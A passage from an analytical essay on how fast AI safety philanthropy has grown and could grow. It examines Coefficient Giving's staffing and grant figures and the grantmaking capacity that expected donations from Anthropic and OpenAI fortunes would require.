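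| How staff are counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth in staff | Growth in giving per person | Share of the increase from staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team, late in each year | 2 | 6 | 3.0 times | 1.14 times | 89% |
| Average over the year | 2 | 4 | 2.0 times | 1.71 times | 56% |
| Investigators only | 2 | 3 | 1.5 times | 2.28 times | 33% |

The second row assumes that the team grew steadily through 2025, and the third assumes that both people on the team in late 2024 were investigating grants. Using Mox's figures raises the shares by less than four percentage points. Staff growth therefore accounts for between a third and nine-tenths of the increase. The same calculation for all of Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risk work from 2019 to 2022, when grants rose sevenfold and staff doubled, gives a share of about 36%.

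Smith reports that Redwood received its $36 million in November 2025. If Coefficient counted the grant as technical giving, it accounts for almost a third of the year's increase, and without it technical giving rose 2.6 times, more slowly than the whole team grew.

These figures don't show that the new staff caused the increase. New grantmakers take most of a year to move enough money to justify hiring them, so people who joined in mid-2025 can't have been responsible for much of that year's total. The technical RFP went out early in the year, when the team was small, and Coefficient simplified its approval process for it so the team could move faster.

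If absorptive capacity had been the limit instead, and the field had already been receiving about as much as it could use well, tripling the money in a year should have pushed grants well below the old bar. The next table applies Berger's estimate of 50% annual growth in fundable projects to technical grants, in millions of dollars. One column assumes that giving matched the pool of good projects in 2023, and the other that the pool was twice as large as giving, as Cotra suggested.

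| Year | Pool if giving matched it in 2023 | Pool if it was twice as large | Actual giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 2024 | 45 | 90 | 46 |
| 2025 | 68 | 135 | 157 |

The first column matches the 2024 figure almost perfectly but falls far short of the 2025 figure. For it to be right, the pool must have more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, or the bar must have dropped. The second column comes much closer to the 2025 figure, and projects left unfunded in earlier years could make up the difference. This supports Cotra's claim that good technical projects were going unfunded in 2023.

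The support is limited, because Berger's 50% figure covered all catastrophic risks and he thought growth might already be slowing. The technical pool may also have grown unusually fast in 2025, as experiments became easier. If Mendel is right that impact per dollar stayed about the same, the funding bar didn't drop much, but the projects could still have been either a backlog of old ones or a sudden supply of new ones.

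### The areas that Good Ventures left

Donors' preferences are likely to leave funding gaps in particular areas, which extra staff can't fill however good the projects are. In 2024, for example, Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of areas and, by default, not to enter new ones in the near future.

Todd wrote in January 2025, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic AI safety funding, so a group it dropped had few other funders to turn to. While recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he had found funding gaps for many Republican-leaning think tanks, work on digital sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally), the rationality community around the LessWrong site, and programmes for high school students.

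The areas affected by the withdrawal made up less than 5% of Good Ventures' annual grantmaking. Even 5% of the $750 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2023 would be under $40 million across all causes, while technical AI grants alone grew by $111 million in 2025. The withdrawal matters a great deal to the groups it affected and may explain why some well-regarded ones still lacked money, but it is too small to have set the overall pace of spending. The effect of the decision not to enter new areas is harder to measure, because grants that nobody investigated leave no record.

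It was also part of a shift toward more donor involvement. Berger wrote in March 2024 that Tuna and Moskovitz would now have a say in some decisions that staff would recently have made alone. Grantmakers who expect a donor to refuse a certain kind of project have little reason to spend weeks investigating one, so a donor's preference can reduce spending even if nobody formally rejects a grant.

### Did shorter timelines speed up giving?

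When beliefs about timelines change, giving should change soon after, unless something else holds it back. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate for its arrival from about 2050 to about 2040. Technical giving then stayed at around $25 million to $30 million for another year.

A revision of that size wouldn't have justified a large increase anyway. Suppose a funder earns 5% a year and wants to spend all its money by the median date. In 2022, moving that date from 28 years away to 18 would have raised its annual spending from 6.7% of capital to 8.6%, an increase of about a quarter. The effect grows much larger as the date gets closer. A funder planning for ten years can spend 13% a year, and one planning for five can spend 23%, nearly six times the 4% that Karnofsky's comments imply for early 2023.

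A reader asked Karnofsky at the time why he was planning for 20 to 50 years when many people expected advanced AI much sooner. He replied that even a median estimate well under 20 years might not justify spending everything by then. A funder might want money in reserve for a "crunch time" just before transformative AI, when it would know better what would help, and a 10% to 25% chance of longer timelines was another reason to keep some back. He would have favoured faster spending if the grants just below the bar had looked good enough, but based on the ranking, he didn't think they were. His view of the available projects therefore limited any effect that shorter timelines might have had on his spending.

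Berger took a similar view in March 2025, when Good Ventures was approaching a rate of giving that would use up its founders' fortune in their lifetimes. Berger called it a central and open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster because timelines seemed to have shortened. The answer would depend heavily on whether Open Philanthropy could find projects able to use the money quickly and well.

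The order of events also counts against timelines as the main cause of growth in 2025. Technical giving more than tripled that year, which Berger attributed to safety research becoming more productive. It was March 2026 before he wrote, in his annual letter, that he had been starting each year half-expecting AI progress to slow and that continued fast progress now looked like the default. He added that Coefficient's leaders had been paying more attention to short timelines in recent months. The AI teams may have changed their minds sooner and pushed for more money, but the letter doesn't describe that.

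The rise in 2026 fits the timelines explanation better, because it came after the change in beliefs. AI's share of Coefficient's giving rose from about 40% in 2025 to roughly half of the $2 billion that Smith said it was on track to give in 2026. Giving to other causes also grew, from about $600 million to about $1 billion. Shorter AI timelines don't easily explain that two-thirds increase, unless a donor wants to do as much good as possible before AI changes the world. Good Ventures' greater willingness to give and more money from other donors probably explain part of the growth in both.

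Muehlhauser attributed the shift towards active grantmaking to shorter timelines. That shift should have slowed giving until new staff arrived, so it is more surprising that AI grants more than doubled in the 2026 figures. Existing staff must each have moved far more money, mainly through very large grants and quicker decisions. A funder that wants badly enough to spend faster can evidently work around a shortage of grantmakers for a year or so, at some risk to the smaller and stranger projects that need grantmakers' attention.

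### The funder's own explanations

Coefficient Giving's *Annual Reviews* contains ten reviews published between March 2017 and March 2026. In the last seven, the chief executives' explanation of what determined the pace of giving changed several times.

| Published | What set the pace |
|---|---|
| May 2020 | A choice to hold giving steady while building up research on priorities |
| April 2021 | Giving steady again; still working out how quickly to raise it |
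| May 2022 | A plan to double giving in a year, with over 30 new staff |
| May 2023 | For longtermist grants, mostly the number and size of good opportunities; assets now tighter |
| March 2024 | Hiring that had been too slow for the opportunities |
| March 2025 | Too few qualified senior candidates, and disappointment with earlier technical grants |
| March 2026 | Scarce grantmaker time |

Berger gave the 2023 and 2024 explanations ten months apart, and they cover many of the same years. They may both be right. A shortage of projects could have limited giving until about 2021, and a shortage of staff after that, as interest in AI grew and FTX's grantees needed a new funder. But a funder can easily confuse the two shortages, because a team with no time to look for projects sees few of them and may conclude that few exist.

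Berger's 2025 explanation is the most candid, since he says the previous year's technical giving was too slow and accepts part of the blame. He thought Open Philanthropy had been judging technical research by its earlier, disappointing results and had been slow to notice that better AI models were making it more useful. If he is right, some of the shortfall in spending in 2023 and 2024 was due to a mistaken belief about what grants could achieve. More grantmakers might have corrected the mistake sooner by talking to researchers, but they might also have made the same mistake.

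### Was thin staffing a choice?

In 2020, Karnofsky wrote that hiring would remain a fairly low priority while Open Philanthropy maintained its current level of giving. A year earlier, he had expected to avoid major growth in giving for the time being. A funder that plans to keep giving the same amount doesn't need many more grantmakers.

Timelines played some part in this decision, though Karnofsky was still trying to find out whether transformative AI was far away. Open Philanthropy had a team working solely on whether there was a strong case that transformative AI was reasonably likely within a couple of decades, and he found the work harder than expected. Karnofsky reported in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that several of the studies were finished, including Cotra's on timelines. Some of the people who might have investigated grants had spent those years researching whether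 the cause deserved more money.

That was defensible for a funder that thought it probably had decades. Money left unspent in 2020 could earn a return and go to better projects later. But a funder can't save grantmakers' hours for later. If Open Philanthropy had had two or three more technical grantmakers in 2020, losing three people in 2021 would have hurt it less, and it would have been better able to respond to the surge of interest in AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

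From 2022 the staff shortage looks less deliberate. Open Philanthropy planned to hire over 100 people in four years and hired 38 in the first, but its technical programme still had no leader for most of that year. Some of the new staff joined new global health programmes. Doubts about technical research probably lowered the technical programme's priority, which was again a choice, but one based on expected results rather than timelines.

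Uncertainty about money also slowed hiring, most clearly in a case outside AI. In March 2023, Open Philanthropy was about to start looking for someone to run its work on lead poisoning, but it waited because it was still deciding how to divide its budget between causes. The work got a dedicated budget that September. Berger called the whole delay, which went back to 2021, a mistake. The catastrophic risk teams opened their large hiring round in the same month, and nobody has said whether the budget review had delayed them too.

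A loss of assets can reduce spending long after the assets recover, because a funder that delays hiring when its assets fall has fewer people to investigate grants later. Much of the staff shortage in 2023 resulted from earlier judgments about how much to give, how promising the research was and how long there was to do it. Someone who looked only at 2023 would miss those causes and blame the shortage itself, because money was available and good projects were waiting.

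## How much capacity the expected fortunes from Anthropic and OpenAI would need

Coefficient's staff moved far more money in 2026 than the year before, but new donors may soon have many times as much to give. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price.

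### How firm the money is

| Source | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the listing price | Public promise |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | $54 billion to $75 billion at the listing price | Announced in October, subject to stockholders' approval |
| Anthropic employees' shares | $232 billion, of which an unknown part will go to charity | Mostly locked up until spring 2027 |
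| OpenAI Foundation's stake | About $130 billion to $220 billion | Already belongs to a charity |

The value of the founders' pledge changes daily with Anthropic's share price. *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개* (Lee, 2026) gives closing prices of $82.79 on 25 November, just below the $83 listing price, and $111.78 on 2 December. That rise added about $39 billion to the pledge's value in a week, dozens of times what Coefficient expected to give to AI safety in all of 2026. The price could fall just as quickly. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) warns that insiders still hold billions of shares they can't yet sell, and that the price may fall when they can.

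Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into the public benefit fund. The lower value in the table counts only shares already issued, and the higher one also counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that, as of October, Anthropic had said little about who would get the money. It did rule out lobbying and political giving. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its AI safety research will continue inside the company and the fund is for other kinds of giving. One possible use is helping people whose jobs AI affects, so safety nonprofits may get little from the fund.

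Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion of equity (Compton 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*), or an average of $44 million each. Many can't sell or donate most of it until spring 2027. The company matches employees' gifts of equity with more shares, and about half of its staff take part in donation matching.

OpenAI is controlled by the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a 26% stake. Olson's estimate of $130 billion for the stake implies that the company is worth $500 billion, while estimates near $220 billion imply about $850 billion. The foundation already owns the shares, so no one has to be persuaded to donate them, but it still has to decide how quickly to spend their value and on what.

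### From $400 billion to an AI safety budget

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a discussion held that July, Berger put the figure at about $40 billion, reasoning that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors might have $400 billion between them and spend 10% of it a year. He was checking Ransohoff's inputs, so his estimate is not independent of hers. Both figures cover all causes, and Berger stressed that the range of possible outcomes is very wide.

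Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who took part in the same discussion, said that wealthy people in earlier booms had given away only about 1% to 1.5% of their wealth a year. At 1.5%, $400 billion would produce $6 billion a year in donations. At 5%, the payout rate of a typical private foundation, it would produce $20 billion.

Nobody knows what share of these fortunes will go to AI safety. The table shows how many billions of dollars a year the field would receive under different assumptions.

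| Share of the $400 billion given each year | 5% goes to AI safety | 12.5% goes to AI safety | 25% goes to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

The highest figure is more than 30 times the lowest, and neither requires an extreme assumption about the donors. Donations at the lowest figure would hardly change the field, since Coefficient alone now gives over three times as much.

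*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models scenarios for the same question. In its main case, the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays level. The field can use only $0.92 billion of it in 2028 and can't use the full amount until 2033, by which time about $20 billion has built up.

The model's starting figures are probably too low. Its figure for 2025 funding is $0.22 billion, although Coefficient alone gave over $0.4 billion that year. Its estimate of how much funding the field could use in 2028 is about what Coefficient was already on track to commit in 2026. A narrower definition of AI safety may explain part of the difference. In the model, capacity grows by about 49% a year after 2028. If it instead grew at that rate from $1 billion in 2026, the field could use the full $6.84 billion about two years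 sooner.

### Staff for $5 billion a year

If AI safety donors wanted to give $5 billion a year, five times what Coefficient planned for 2026, the number of grantmakers they would need would depend on how much money each one moves. Recent estimates and forecasts of that amount range from about $10 million to $100 million. The last column starts from 45 grantmakers, the middle of Hazell's estimate for the whole field, and assumes that number grows 30% a year, about the rate at which he thinks Coefficient's catastrophic risk staff grew from 2022 to 2025.

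| Money moved per grantmaker | Grantmakers needed | Years to reach that number |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 500 | 9.2 |
| $30 million | 167 | 5.0 |
| $100 million | 50 | 0.4 |

Finding enough grantmakers is much harder than paying them. Coefficient has often hired fewer people than it wanted, but even 167 grantmakers would cost little more than 1% of the money they distributed.

The last row is harder to achieve than it looks, because 50 grantmakers working 1,200 hours each would have to move about $83,000 an hour to reach $5 billion. That is more than the $75,000 an hour in the earlier illustration of someone who only renews $3 million grants. Spending $5 billion would take almost 1,700 grants of that size, or 167 grantees that could each use $30 million a year. Redwood and Epoch have only just reached roughly that size. Fewer grantmakers can manage $5 billion only if the field already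 has many large organisations, which somebody must first help create.

The organisations would also need people. At $250,000 per person, $5 billion would employ 20,000 people. Abramovitch counted about 1,400 people working on AI safety, and even if the true number is three times that, the field would have to grow almost fivefold. If half of the money went to compute, the rest would still employ 10,000 people.

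Advising new donors also takes time. If half of Anthropic's employees wanted help with their giving and each needed 20 hours a year, advisers would spend 53,000 hours a year on them. That is full-time work for 44 people, about as many as now investigate grants in the entire field. Pooled funds reduce this work because one adviser's recommendation can serve many donors. Platforms such as Lightcone Commons, where donors share evaluators, can also reduce it.

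Reich thinks rich people in Silicon Valley want to give effectively, spend the money in their lifetimes and avoid having a large staff, but can usually do only two of the three. He suggests giving through organisations like Coefficient, which already has about 180 staff. Berger expects well under half of the new money to follow Coefficient's advice, partly because the OpenAI Foundation controls roughly half of the money and will make its own decisions.

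### How long useful spending would take to grow

Berger estimated that the pool of fundable projects had been growing by 50% a year, which is one guide to how fast giving could rise without lowering the funding bar. At that rate, useful spending that started at $1 billion in 2026 would reach $5 billion in about four years, or in 2.3 years if it doubled every year instead. The table shows both paths in billions of dollars and how much would go unused each year if donors offered $5 billion a year from 2027.

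| Year | Usable at 50% growth | Unused | Usable if it doubles | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – |
| 2027 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2028 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2029 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 5.1 | 0 | 16.0 | 0 |

The slower path leaves nearly $8 billion unspent by the end of 2029, and the faster one leaves $4 billion. A patient donor could invest that money and spend it later. But if a donor expects transformative AI by 2029, most of it would be spent too late to help, which is a good reason to accept a lower bar for grants in 2027.

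Both paths may start too high, because the $1 billion includes commitments that grantees will spend over several years. If the field could use only $700 million in 2026, the slower path would take almost a year longer. Technical giving more than tripled in 2025, so faster growth is possible, but it started from less than $50 million. Tripling from $1 billion in a year would require finding $2 billion of extra projects.

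### Giving before the new money arrives

Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that donors who expected a surge of Anthropic money should give sooner. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he reasoned that donors' dollars are worth more now if a lot of money is about to reach the charities they care about.

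Suppose other donors will give an organisation $2 million this year and $20 million next year. An extra $200,000 adds 10% to its budget if it arrives this year, but only 1% next year. The early money can also pay for a manager or recruiter, so the organisation can use more of the $20 million when it comes. Coefficient is trying to spend faster for much the same reason, and Berger adds that there may be fewer urgent gaps once other funders arrive.

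The money may never come, since nobody is legally forced to honour these promises. In a Fortune (2026) essay, two advisers to wealthy technology donors described the results of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, as underwhelming. This weakens Kaufman's argument less than it may seem to, because if next year's funding stays at $2 million, the donor who gave early has lost nothing compared with waiting.

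The money may also go elsewhere. Donors linked to Anthropic may prefer global health or political campaigns, and one founder plans to give to a government savings programme for American children. Transformer suggests that groups that oppose the AI companies, such as PauseAI, are unlikely to receive much. METR, which tests AI models, doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, so it can't use the founders' money. Early gifts to groups like these are still useful because the groups may need outside donors for years.

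The most serious problem is that AI share prices may crash, which would hurt the new donors and existing donors whose wealth is tied to AI. The next table assumes that an extra dollar is worth half as much to an organisation with twice the budget. The value of a dollar given this year, when other donors give $2 million, is set at 1.

| What other donors give next year | Value of a dollar saved until then |
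|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.1 |
| $2 million | 1 |
| $500,000 | 4 |

If a surge and no change are equally likely, a saved dollar is worth 0.55 on average, so the donor should give now. But with a 50% chance of a surge, a 30% chance of no change and a 20% chance that funding falls to $500,000, a saved dollar is worth 1.15 on average, and waiting becomes slightly better. A fairly small risk of a crash can therefore reverse Kaufman's conclusion.

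A donor can get most of both benefits by giving now and letting the organisation keep part of the money in reserve, invested in something other than AI shares. The organisation can then start hiring at once and still pay its staff if other donors stop giving. The donor has to trust the organisation more than they would when funding a single project.

### Spending more for each hour of review

A funder with too few grantmakers could look for uses of money that require less investigation per dollar.

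| Use | Why it needs less review | What the funder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Large renewals | Grantmakers already know the organisation | New people and ideas, and grantees' independence from one funder |
| Compute | A single purchase can cost tens of millions | Benefits for policy groups and others that run few experiments |
| Prizes | The funder pays only for finished results | Work that is hard to judge, and people who can't afford to work unpaid |
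| Endowments | One decision replaces years of renewals | Speed, and the power to stop funding |

Large renewals are the simplest option. Doubling the budgets of ten organisations that each spend $30 million a year would use another $300 million a year, and investigating each for 400 hours would occupy only about three and a half grantmakers. But the organisations would have to double in size, and they would probably recruit many of the same researchers. The ten groups would also have great influence over which ideas the field takes seriously.

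Buying compute avoids the hiring problem, at least for technical work. A funder could buy $500 million of it and let researchers at many organisations apply for shares, but somebody would still have to decide who gets how much. If the funder gave it to anyone who asked, people might run expensive experiments that taught them little. Smaller purchases spread over time would let the funder stop if researchers ran out of good uses for it.

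Funders judge prize entries after the work is done. Prizes suit problems where success is easy to recognise, such as breaking a security system or proving a specified theorem. Rules for a prize that rewards good advice to a government are much harder to write. A $10 million prize may also attract 200 entries. At 20 hours each, reading them would take 4,000 hours, which is more than three grantmakers could do in a year. Entrants need another source of income while they work, unless the funder also pays some of them in advance.

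Endowments can take enormous sums with very little staff time, but they spend slowly. At 5% a year, a $1 billion endowment pays out $50 million. Donors who wanted to support $5 billion of work a year this way would have to set aside $100 billion, almost as much as the founders' pledge was worth at the listing price. An endowment that the recipient must spend down over five years is better for donors with short timelines. With a 5% return, $1 billion would provide about $230 million a year over those five years.

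Reich thinks universities could also absorb $100 million or even $1 billion fairly quickly, though he was talking about philanthropy in general, not AI safety. A university already has buildings, payroll and legal staff, so a new AI safety institute there would have less to set up. The institute would still need researchers who know the subject, and the university might use the gift to pay for work it already planned to do.

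### Would more grantmakers bring in more donors?

Most of these calculations treat the donors' budgets as fixed, but Hazell expects donors to give more when skilled grantmakers bring them good projects. Busy employees who suddenly become rich have little time to study charities, so they may need this help more than earlier donors did.

Without it, many may use a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them a tax deduction immediately and lets them choose charities later. In the Asterisk discussion, Reich called these funds a scandal because the law doesn't require the owner ever to give the money away. Berger was less worried because he believed they paid out around 20% a year on average, well above the 5% typical of private foundations. Reich replied that the average doesn't show that some people leave their money untouched for decades.

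Suppose an adviser who costs $400,000 a year persuades one donor with $100 million to give away 10% a year instead of 1.5%. Charities would receive an extra $8.5 million a year, over 20 times what the adviser costs. The adviser deserves less credit if the donor would have sped up anyway, and the extra money helps AI safety only if there are good projects to fund. Coefficient and other funders could test whether advisers speed up giving by asking new donors how much they had planned to give before anyone advised them.

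An essay in Fortune (2026) argues that America's 1.8 million nonprofits already handle about $600 billion of donations a year and could put AI fortunes to good use. This is a reasonable case against building much new capacity for food banks or job training, but a much weaker one for AI safety, where funders say that many of the organisations they want don't exist.

Three days after the listing, Pollard reported that nonprofits did not expect an immediate windfall. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, had spoken to a couple of Anthropic employees and expected more support for animal charities, but thought organisations should avoid relying on any one donor. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, was already preparing to expand, although its chief executive said he couldn't predict what would happen.

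In February 2026, before the listing, Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth of shares, but Transformer reported in March that buyers were struggling to find sellers. Many employees seemed to expect the shares to rise in value. Someone who expects AI to advance very quickly has a reason to donate soon, but also a reason to hold AI shares for as long as possible, and it isn't obvious which reason will be stronger.

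Funders have to decide about hiring before they know how much capacity they will need. A funder that opened a hiring round in January 2027 would probably make the first payments on a new grantmaker's own grants between September 2027 and January 2028, several months after most Anthropic employees are free to sell or donate their shares.
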